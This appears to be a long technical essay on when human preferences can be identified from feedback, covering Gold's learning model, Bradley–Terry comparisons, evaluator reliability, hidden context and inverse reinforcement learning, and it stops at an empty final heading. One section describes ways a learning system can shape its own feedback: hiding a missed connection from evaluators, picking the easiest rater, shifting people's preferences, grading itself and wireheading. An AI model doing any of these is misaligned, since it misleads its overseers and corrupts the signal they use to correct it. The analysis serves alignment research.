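# Identifying human preferences from feedback when nobody can define them, and when the learner affects the feedback

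## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is artificial intelligence research on how a system could infer what people value from their judgements and behaviour, without anyone first writing those values down. It draws on people's ability, in many areas of life, to judge particular cases without being able to state the rule behind their judgements. For example, a native English speaker knows that "The boy kicked Mary" is a sentence and that "Kicked Mary the boy" is not, and can judge most other strings of words just as quickly. Few speakers could write down a grammar that settles every case, and linguists are still working on one.

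The verdicts can still pick out a grammar. Suppose a linguist has a hundred candidate grammars and knows that one is correct. The linguist finds a string that two of the grammars treat differently, asks the speaker about it, and crosses out the grammar that doesn't match the answer. Repeating this leaves one grammar after at most ninety-nine questions. The speaker never states a rule, and might not recognise the remaining grammar as their own.

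At first sight, values resemble grammar. Someone can say that one outcome is better than another without being able to say what makes outcomes good in general. Writing down an answer anyway is risky, because a machine will act as programmed, and, as Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem*, the formal specification could match its programmers' intentions poorly. So it matters whether judgements about particular outcomes can determine a specification of a person's values, as judgements about sentences can determine a grammar. It also matters whether they still can when the learner, the artificial system that infers the values, affects those judgements. Unlike a speaker's judgement of a sentence, which does not depend on the grammar the linguist favours, a user's judgement of a recommendation may well depend on what the system recommended last month.

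### What "definable" can mean

"Defining" human values can mean several things, and only some of them matter for learning those values. This affects the common objection that no system can learn human values because nobody can define them.

A person's values are explicitly definable, in the everyday sense, if someone can write down a statement that specifies how valuable every outcome is. Nobody can currently write an equivalent statement for English grammar, but the linguist with the hundred candidates did not need one.

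"Definable" can also mean that the learner can represent the right candidate. Every learner considers only a certain range of value specifications, called its hypothesis class. If the speaker's language has relative clauses but none of the linguist's hundred grammars allows them, no number of verdicts from the speaker could lead the linguist to the right grammar.

Finally, someone who says that values cannot be defined may mean that there is no fact to find. A speaker might accept an odd sentence on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, with no stable rule behind either judgment. In that case, no grammar we could list is the correct one for that sentence, and a procedure that returns an answer anyway has defined the speaker's grammar rather than learned it. The same could be true of parts of what a person values.

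A learner can identify a person's preferences only if there is a fact about what the person prefers and the learner's hypothesis class includes those preferences. The person does not need to state them. Even if the person could describe their values perfectly, a learner that relied only on the person's judgements would still miss those values if its hypothesis class left them out.

### Identification in the limit

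E. Mark Gold gave the standard model of this kind of learning in 1967, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains its logic. There is a true rule, and the learner has a set of candidate rules, called its hypothesis class. Examples arrive one at a time, and the learner guesses a candidate after each one. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the true rule and never changes its guess after that, which Gold called identification in the limit. There is no deadline, and nobody tells the learner when it has succeeded. One strategy Gold used is to put the candidates in a fixed order and always guess the first one that fits all the examples so far.

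For example, suppose a person accepts or rejects train journeys, and a learner has four candidate rules. Rule A accepts any journey under four hours. Rule B accepts any direct journey. Rule C accepts any journey that is both direct and under four hours, and rule D accepts any journey that is either.

| Journey | The person's verdict | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, three hours | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
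| One change, three hours | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Direct, five hours | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept |

All four rules fit the first journey, so the learner guesses A. The journey with a change rules out A and D, and the learner moves to B. The five-hour journey rules out B. Only C is left, so if the true rule is on the list, it is C.

In this example, the learner ruled out rules using only the person's rejections. Suppose instead that it sees only journeys that the person accepts. Every journey that satisfies C also satisfies A, B and D, so a learner that starts with A will never have a reason to leave it. In this small case, the learner can avoid the problem by ordering the list from narrow to broad, starting with C, and giving up a narrow rule only when the person accepts a journey that falls outside it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024)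 restates Gold's result that accepted examples are enough to find the right rule in any finite list.

With an infinite list of candidates, identification can be impossible for any learner that sees only accepted journeys. Suppose journeys differ only in length, in whole hours, and the candidates are "accepts up to one hour", "accepts up to two hours" and so on without end, together with "accepts any length". In Johnson's version of Gold's proof, the learner sees one-hour journeys until it settles on the one-hour rule, then two-hour journeys as well until it settles on the two-hour rule, and so on. If the learner keeps moving to the next rule for ever, the examples are exactly those of a person who accepts any length, but the learner never settles on that rule. If it stops moving, the examples can continue in a way that makes its last guess wrong. Johnson stresses that this holds for every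 learner, including one with a sensible bias such as a preference for simpler rules.

The trap disappears when the learner gets verdicts of both kinds. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates Gold's result that a learner can identify the true candidate in any countable class from labelled examples. A class is countable if its members fit into a numbered list. The result holds because only finitely many wrong candidates come before the true one in the list, and each eventually gets a labelled example wrong. Johnson notes that a learner that has to be a computer program can do somewhat less.

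All of this assumes that the true rule is on the list. Suppose the person in the table also refuses any train that arrives after ten at night, and none of the four rules mentions arrival times. A learner that sees verdicts on every kind of journey will eventually see the person reject a direct three-hour train that arrives at midnight. This removes C and leaves the list empty, which is a sign that something is wrong. A learner that sees only accepted journeys gets no such sign and keeps recommending midnight trains. A practical system has to allow for occasional mistakes by the person, and the outcome can be as bad for a learner that does so. It can attribute the midnight rejections to mistakes and settle, with growing confidence, on whichever rule fits least badly.

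Some kinds of feedback also leave candidates tied even when the true rule is on the list. Li and colleagues study a learner that receives pairs of items and knows only that their correct labels differ. If the items are journeys, one in each pair is acceptable, but the learner isn't told which. A rule and its exact reverse fit the same pairs, so no number of pairs can tell them apart, though a single labelled journey would. Values are partially identifiable when even unlimited feedback of a given kind leaves a set of candidates that it cannot separate. Such a set can still be useful. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) relaxes Gold's criterion by letting the learner name up to *k* candidates at a time. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the right candidate is always among them. Whether a short list is good enough for a system that has to act depends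 on whether its candidates recommend the same actions.

Johnson doubts that cognitive scientists can learn much about children from Gold's theorem, for reasons that also bear on value learning. A learner that succeeds in the limit can take any amount of time to do so, whereas a child learns a language after about 4.3 million sentences, according to an estimate that Johnson cites. A learner also fails by the theorem's standard if even one sequence of examples misleads it, however strange the sequence. Johnson compares this with Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which doesn't worry people who use calculators. The comparison is fair for the lengthening train journeys, where the learner fails only if somebody chooses the examples in response to its guesses. It is much less reassuring for ties, because ordinary data from an honest person can't separate two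 candidates that predict the same feedback. Most of the difficulties in value learning are of this sort.

A system can sometimes produce valid outputs without identifying the rule that makes them valid. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that for any countable list of infinite languages, there is an algorithm that sees only positive examples from one of them and, after some point, produces only new, valid strings of that language. The algorithm may never identify the language. By the same reasoning, a booking system could keep proposing acceptable journeys without ever learning the person's rule. However, the algorithm may draw its strings from an ever smaller share of the language. Validity also doesn't distinguish better journeys from worse ones. To choose the better of two acceptable journeys, the system needs some information about how the person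 ranks them.

### Rewards, policies and responses

A reward function represents what someone values by assigning a number, *R*(*s*, *a*), to each action *a* in each situation *s*. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function makes some policies better than others, but many reward functions can favour the same policy. For example, doubling every number in *R* does not change which policy is best.

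The learner sees a person's feedback or behaviour, never their reward function directly. To infer the person's values, it needs a response model, which is an assumption about how those values produce the feedback or behaviour. In the grammar example, the response model was that a speaker accepts a string exactly when their grammar allows it. Real speakers are sometimes tired or mishear, so a more careful model would give each answer a probability, *P*(answer | question, *R*).

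A reward function *R* is identifiable if no other member of the hypothesis class gives the same probabilities as *R* for every answer to every question the learner can ask. Identification differs from estimation, which concerns how close a learner can get with the data it has. Suppose a person accepts the late train on 73 per cent of the evenings when a system offers it. A hundred answers give that rate to within about nine percentage points, and a million give it to within a tenth of a point. The person might want the late train on 73 evenings in a hundred and always press the right button, or want it every evening and press the wrong button 27 times in a hundred. More answers make the estimate of the rate more precise but don't help the learner tell these two explanations apart. For that, it needs a different kind of question or an assumption about how often people press the wrong button.

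A rule can also be identifiable without any guarantee about how much data it takes to find it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner can guess the even-length language until a string of odd length appears and then switch, and in the limit it will be right. But if the true language is the larger one, the first million examples or more may still have even length, so no number of examples guarantees that the learner's guess is correct.

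### How a learner enters its own data

The proposal to build agents that learn their values goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey was worried about reinforcement learning, the method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Collecting reward is not a human goal, and Dewey expected very capable agents of this kind to work at cross-purposes to people. A value learner starts instead with a pool of possible utility functions, which score whole histories of what the agent did and observed. It values a history *h* at

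Σ *P*(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*),

where the sum runs over the utility functions *U* in the pool. Dewey claims that such an agent could learn any initially unknown utility function, provided that its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. The proviso carries much of the weight. The designers' idea of evidence sits in the term *P*(*U* | *h*), and *h* includes the agent's own actions.

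An agent of this design might therefore try to make a convenient utility function end up as the likely one. According to the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading*, Dewey's answer is that the agent cannot do this deliberately as long as its probabilities are well behaved, because an agent that updates properly expects its probabilities to stay the same on average across the things it might observe. The post also questions how much safety this provides. An agent that starts with one utility function and some rules for revising it can develop in surprising directions, including something close to wireheading, where an agent obtains the signal of success without succeeding. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when certain kinds of agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

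Feedback is learner-dependent when its content or selection depends on what the learner did. In Gold's model, the true rule stays the same whatever the learner guesses, every example is correct, and the learner cannot ask questions, so the feedback is never learner-dependent. Elsewhere, feedback can depend on the learner in at least five ways, all of which could occur in a system that books train journeys.

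- It can choose the question. If it never offers night trains, it gets no verdicts on them.
- It can change what evaluators see. An evaluator who reads a summary that omits a missed connection may approve a journey they would otherwise have rejected.
- It can choose whose answer counts, for example by asking whichever member of a family is easiest to please.
- It can change the person. Someone who has taken night trains for a year because the system kept booking them may have come to prefer them.
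- It can write the labels, by grading journeys itself and then learning from its own grades.

These ways of affecting feedback do different kinds of damage, and choosing the question need not do any. The linguist with the hundred grammars finished sooner by choosing every question, because the speaker's answers stayed true whichever strings came up. A misleading summary doesn't change the evaluator's values, but it makes their verdict a poor guide to the journey that took place. When the system picks who answers or changes what a person likes, each verdict may be sincere, but the system has helped determine what there is to learn. If the system makes its own labels, it can collect data indefinitely without hearing from a person.

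## Choosing between two answers: what comparisons reveal

Comparisons are easiest to learn from when the learner has no influence over them. Suppose a person repeatedly sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they like better. Someone other than the learner chose the pairs, and the person's values don't change. Companies that build chatbots collect feedback in roughly this form for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward function to people's choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

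The usual response model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It says that a person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Two answers of equal reward each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. The person perceives the value of each answer with some random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic.

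Under this model, unlimited comparisons determine *r* up to an added constant. The log-odds that *x* beats *y*, which is the logarithm of the probability that *x* wins divided by the probability that it loses, equals *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*). So any other reward function *r*′ that gives the same probabilities for every pair must also give the same differences, which means *r*′(*x*) − *r*(*x*) is the same for every answer. Adding a constant to *r* changes no difference, so no comparison can rule it out. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the value of one reference answer determines the constant. The learner doesn't need to see every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons links each answer to every other.

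In RLHF, both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the constant can differ from question to question. This is harmless when a chatbot chooses between answers to one question. But if an answer to one question scores 5 and an answer to another scores 3, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

For example, suppose answer A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. The gaps in reward are then about 1 and 2, so A is about 3 above C and should beat it about 95 per cent of the time. If A beats C only 80 per cent of the time over thousands of comparisons, that implies a gap of about 1.4. No reward function can make the gap both 1.4 and 3, so the model is wrong for this person. Three answers give three win rates but only two independent gaps, so the third win rate can be used to test the model. Ten answers give 45 win rates and only nine independent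 gaps, so a learner with plenty of data can test the model thoroughly.

Passing the test doesn't show that *r* is what the person values. If someone is always a little too impressed by confident answers, their choices can still fit the model perfectly, but *r* will then include that bias.

### Where the scale comes from

The comparisons alone do not show that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. If the person's errors follow a normal rather than a Gumbel distribution, the same win rates imply a ratio of about 1.9, and A should beat C about 96 per cent of the time. Telling 96 per cent from 95 per cent would take well over a thousand comparisons. If we assume only that a larger gap means a higher chance of winning, we can still rank the answers, but the ratio could be any number above 1.

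Comparing more answers can recover some of this information. If B beats some answer D exactly as often as D beats C, then D's value is halfway between theirs, whatever the shape of the curve. But no set of answers determines the unit of value. A gap of 1 means that the higher-valued answer wins 73 per cent of the time, so the unit depends on how inconsistent the person is. Someone whose values were twice as far apart and whose errors were twice as large would choose each answer just as often.

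The problem grows when the amount of error differs from one answer to another. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each answer has an average reward *r* and a spread *s*. A large spread can represent disagreement between people. They prove that comparisons stay the same if we add a constant to every *r*, or multiply every *r* and every *s* by the same positive number. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the ambiguity from multiplication only because it fixes the spread in advance.

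Their remedy is to collect two extra yes-or-no labels for each answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose we put "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1 on the reward scale. If an answer passes as acceptable 84 per cent of the time and as good 50 per cent of the time, the normal curve gives it an average of 1 and a spread of 1. Another answer might pass 69 per cent and 50 per cent of the time, which gives an average of 1 and a spread of 2. The two would tie in a direct comparison, yet the labels distinguish them. In general, with thresholds *t*₁ and *t*₂, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ for the points on the standard normal curve that match the two pass rates,

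*s* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = *t*₁ + *s* · *z*₁.

The proof requires the labels to reflect the same underlying judgements as the comparisons. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues got the labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, which may not share the judgements of the people who made the comparisons. The method outperformed its rivals on four datasets with split votes, but this doesn't show that it recovered people's actual averages and spreads.

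### Comparing sequences of actions

People who train robots or game-playing programs often compare short clips of behaviour. To learn from their choices, the learner needs an assumption about what they respond to in a clip, usually the sum of the rewards collected during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives an example where this assumption seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clip, so the assumption implies that people would tend to prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

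They propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

*V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + *V*(end)),

where *V* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its situation gets much worse during the clip.

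Knox and colleagues prove that if people's comparisons follow regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, meaning one with the same optimal policies. A clip has zero regret, the lowest possible, exactly when every action in it is optimal. The clips a person ranks highest are therefore the optimal ones, and together they show which actions are optimal in each situation, which determines the optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not the person makes random errors, but it assumes that every possible pair of clips of a given length is compared repeatedly.

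When people compare clips by summed reward, their answers can fail to identify the optimal policies in three ways, one of which arises when the person never makes errors. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or to win some amount *w*. The gamble is worth taking if *w* is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, the person ranks the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last, so the learner can't tell whether to gamble. Someone who judged by regret would rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe clip when *w* is 11, and below it when *w* is 9. Errors would help the learner, because under the logistic model it could use their frequency to infer how much the clips differ in reward.

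Adding a constant to the reward for every step can also change the best policy when a task can end early. If each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. This change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so comparing them can't reveal it. Comparisons of single-step clips also contain no information about how much the person discounts later rewards. RLHF for language models usually relies on such comparisons, because it treats a whole answer as one step.

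Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and asking them to compare clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured prediction error by cross-entropy, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These scores mean giving a typical answer a probability of about 54 and 57 per cent, so much of what people chose remained unexplained. Learning with the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often when there was little data, though both models did so every time when there was a lot.

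The experiment supports regret as a response model, but the researchers had told people what to value. The regret model also makes a stronger assumption, that the person can recognise the best course of action from any situation. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut will judge clips against the wrong best route, and the learner could treat that mistake as a preference. The researchers made optimal play in the delivery game hard to work out, and the regret model still predicted better, so it can tolerate some violation of this assumption.

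### Evaluators who may be unreliable

Feedback usually comes from several evaluators, and some are more reliable than others. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each evaluator *k* a trust value *α*ₖ and replace the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with

*α*ₖ · (*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)).

An evaluator with a positive trust value tends to choose the better option, one with a value of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative value tends to choose the worse option. The learner has to estimate the reward function and the trust values together.

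Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the product of the two unchanged. So if three evaluators answer honestly and a fourth reports the opposite of the truth, the data are equally consistent with one honest evaluator, three who report the opposite, and a reversed reward function. A robot trained on the reversed function would aim for whatever the three honest evaluators like least.

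Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough overlap in what the evaluators judge, the only remaining ambiguities are the added constant and a common rescaling, which may be negative. Limiting the size of the trust values leaves only the constant and the sign ambiguous. The overlap matters because an evaluator who shares no pairs with anyone else could have any trust value. For example, if only one evaluator compares A with B, and only another compares B with C, we can double the gap between A and B and halve the first evaluator's trust without changing any prediction.

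To choose the sign, the method relies on reliable evaluators outnumbering contrary ones. It starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every evaluator, so the majority decides the initial direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable evaluators and one contrary one, it always chose the correct sign, but with one reliable evaluator and three contrary ones, it never did. The learner cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether most evaluators are reliable or contrary. Knowing that one particular evaluator is reliable would determine the sign, provided that the overlap conditions hold, just as one labelled journey can distinguish a rule from its reverse. The proof does not apply to the robot-control experiments, because the evaluators judged separate pairs, but the method still often learned good policies.

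Treating a contrary evaluator as unreliable also relies on a normative assumption. Someone who sincerely wants the opposite of what the others want gives the same answers as someone who misread the instructions and always picks the worse option, so the method reverses both people's votes.

### Pooling people who disagree

Most RLHF data leave out who made each comparison. Suppose that 60 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, A wins with 60 per cent. A would win by the same margin if the minority valued B at 1, but B's average would then be 0.4, which is lower than A's. So no number of votes can show which answer has the higher average.

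Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data. They prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts low-income students badly.

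They also prove that standard training, which fits the Bradley–Terry model to pooled data, instead ranks answers by their Borda count if all pairs come up equally often. An answer's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is its average chance of winning against the other available answers. Suppose the 60 per cent who prefer A to B also prefer B to a third answer, C, while the other 40 per cent rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent. The fitted reward function therefore puts B above A, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C in the data, it would have put A first.

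Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority in this example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

Pooling can also explain why a set of comparisons fails the Bradley–Terry test. If A beats B in 73 per cent of comparisons, B beats C in 88 per cent and A beats C in 80 per cent, no single reward function with logistic errors fits the results. But a population in which nobody makes errors would produce these rates if 61 per cent ranked the answers A > B > C, 20 per cent B > C > A, 12 per cent A > C > B and 7 per cent B > A > C.

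Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled fitting recovers the ranking by average value even when people disagree, provided that their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The example with the values 0 and 10 does not meet this condition because people differ far more about B than about A.

To look for the effect in real data, they used a dataset in which half the comparisons favour the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, without telling the learner which was which. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both kinds of comparison raised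 the figure to 25.1 per cent. They then trained models that give each answer a range of scores, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. For one of these models, ranking this way cut the figure from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

A range of scores can therefore be a useful warning that people disagree or instructions conflict, but it doesn't reliably measure by how much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who answered, a large class of standard methods cannot consistently estimate how much the strength of a preference varies between people.

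### Asking the same person again

Knowing who answered helps most when the same person answers the same question more than once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a question on which votes split evenly. Everyone might be choosing erratically, people might be divided into two firm camps, or nobody might have a preference but the form forces them to choose. Anonymous votes look the same in all three cases, but two changes to the procedure distinguish them.

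| Cause of the even split | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | People choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses erratically | half the time | half the time | never |
| Two firm camps | half the time | never | never |
| Nobody has a preference | half the time | half the time | always |

These causes can also be mixed. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions and offering a "no preference" option are together enough to determine how much disagreement is lasting and what share of people have no preference. They tested this only on artificial data. The proof assumes that, apart from the influence of a person's stable views, their second answer doesn't depend on their first. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will appear to have a firmer preference than they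 do. Lasting disagreement may also come from a lasting misunderstanding, and changing a question's wording can shift answers in ways that repeating the question won't reveal.

Repetition can even recover averages. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same known level of noise. If a person picks A over B with probability *p*, their reward gap, up to the known noise level, is the infinite sum

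(*p* − (1 − *p*)) + (*p*² − (1 − *p*)²)/2 + (*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³)/3 + …

One answer from each person is enough to estimate the population averages of the first two terms, because the second is always half the first. Estimating the average of the third term takes three answers per person, because it depends on how likely a person is to pick A, or B, three times in a row. Later terms require longer runs of answers, but they shrink quickly unless people are almost certain of their choice. To rank options whose average values differ by at least Δ, the number of repeats per person and task needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Existing datasets often have too few answers per person even for this. They cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users,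 an average of fewer than three each.

In the example with values of 0 and 10, the minority would pick A over B only about once in 22,000 answers, so measuring how strongly they feel would take a very large number of repeats. The method also measures how much people care by how consistently they choose. If some people are more decisive than others without caring more, their preferences will count for too much, and more repeats will not correct this unless the learner knows each person's noise level.

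## Observing a person who plans optimally

People's actions are also evidence of what they value. If someone takes the slow train to the coast every Saturday, we can guess, without asking them, that they like the coast or the train. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for making such guesses. It starts with the policy that someone follows and looks for the reward function that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy.

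In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied a person who plans optimally. In every situation, the person takes an action that leads to the highest possible total reward. The total is discounted, meaning each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number *γ* between 0 and 1. The learner watches without interfering. In the ideal case, it knows *γ* and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and it has watched long enough to know the person's whole policy.

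A learner that only has to act in the same circumstances can copy the person's policy and ignore the reward function, which becomes useful when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with a warning by the economist Robert Lucas. A change in government policy changes how people make decisions, so a model that merely fits their past behaviour may fail to predict what they do afterwards.

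### Why zero fits any behaviour

If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same total, so whatever the person does is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and zero is only the simplest case of it. Suppose that rewards depend only on the situation the person is in. The immediate reward is then the same for every available action, and actions differ only in where they lead. The person's policy is optimal exactly when, in every situation *s*, their action *a*\* satisfies

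Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*\*) · *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

for every alternative *a*. Here *V*(*s*′) is the total reward that the person goes on to collect from *s*′, and the sums run over the situations that could come next. Zero rewards make both sides zero. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together.

If rewards can also depend on the action, we can fit any behaviour with a reward function that gives the same positive reward for whatever the person does and zero for anything else. A robot that learned this reward function would repeat the person's old actions in a new environment, whatever the consequences.

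Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the person's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but the person's behaviour doesn't show that the margin is wide. If someone only slightly prefers the coast to staying at home, this method would infer a strong preference.

### Potential shaping

Some of the remaining ambiguity has a simple structure, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, with zero for situations in which the episode is over. Then replace the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for moving from *s* to *s*′ by

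*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. If the person passes through situations *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

(*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + *γ*(*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + *γ*²(*γ*Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) + …

The term *γ*Φ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later term cancels the same way, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). (If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero.) Since the starting point doesn't depend on what the person does next, every policy's total changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

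For example, suppose a person at a station can either return home ("leave") or take the train to the coast ("go"). The only thing to do at the coast is get off and enjoy the beach ("exit"), which ends the trip. We ignore discounting and compare two reward functions.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 5 |
| Exit | 10 | 5 |
| Leave | 3 | 3 |
| Total for going to the coast | 10 | 10 |
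| Total for going if the train turns back | 0 | 5 |

Under reward 1, the person cares only about the beach, while under reward 2 they enjoy the ride as much as the beach. A potential of 5 at the coast and zero elsewhere turns reward 1 into reward 2, and under both, going is worth 10 and leaving is worth 3. Suppose a storm damages the line, so the train turns back before the coast and the trip ends. Going is then worth 0 under reward 1 and 5 under reward 2, while leaving is still worth 3, so the person should leave under reward 1 but go under reward 2. The learner can't tell which the person would want, however many ordinary Saturdays it has watched.

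This is consistent with the proof, which works in any environment because it recalculates the shaping when the environment changes. Once "go" no longer leads to the coast, it loses its extra 5. The learner can't make this correction, because it can't determine whether the 5 is reward for the beach, given early, or comes from a liking for trains.

### Behaviour with some noise

If the person sometimes takes a worse action, this can help the learner, as errors did when people compared clips. The usual response model makes the probability of action *a* in situation *s* proportional to

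exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / *λ*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* now and continuing in the same noisy way, and *λ* is the noise level. For two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with *Q*/*λ* in place of reward.

Under this model, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002 for economists' models of choice, and Cao and colleagues proved it for inverse reinforcement learning. Two reward functions *r*₁ and *r*₂ produce the same noisy policy exactly when there is a potential Φ such that

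*r*₁(*s*, *a*) − *r*₂(*s*, *a*) = Φ(*s*) − *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · Φ(*s*′)

for every situation and action. In one direction, the reason is that shaping adds the same number to *Q* for every action in a situation, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the other direction, Cao and colleagues show that any guess about the value of each situation to the person, combined with the observed policy, gives exactly one reward function that fits. With *n* situations and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* rewards to find. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to one. This leaves *n* numbers free, one for each situation.

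With a noise level of 1, the person at the station would leave about once in 1,100 visits, because going is better by 7. This behavior rules out zero rewards, under which they would leave half the time, but it doesn't show how the trip's value divides between the ride and the beach. For example, the ride could be worth −20 and the beach 30. As with comparisons, the unit of value depends on the noise level, which the learner has to know.

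The noise has two standard explanations, and Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that they predict identical behaviour. Economists assume that each time the person chooses, every option has some extra appeal that the observer can't see, drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Machine-learning researchers assume that the person gets a small bonus for varying their actions. An unusual choice isn't a mistake under either explanation. The next section covers the harder case of people who do make mistakes, of a kind the learner doesn't know.

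### Assumptions that settle the potential

Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, which Kang uses as an example, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model from the start. At the station, if we know the beach is worth 10 and leaving is worth 3, a gap of 7 means the ride is worth 0.

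Kang describes this as a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. It is harmless while circumstances stay the same, but a false value can lead to wrong predictions when they change. Suppose we set both "exit" and "leave" to zero for convenience. We would then calculate a value of 7 for the ride and expect the person to board a train that turns back, but under reward 1 they would usually go home.

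Another approach assumes that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method designed to learn the reward and the potential separately. Under this assumption it can separate them, but only if actions have predictable results, the situations are suitably connected and training reaches an exact solution. If the person cares about the ride itself, the true reward function isn't among those the learner considers.

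### More environments and different discount rates

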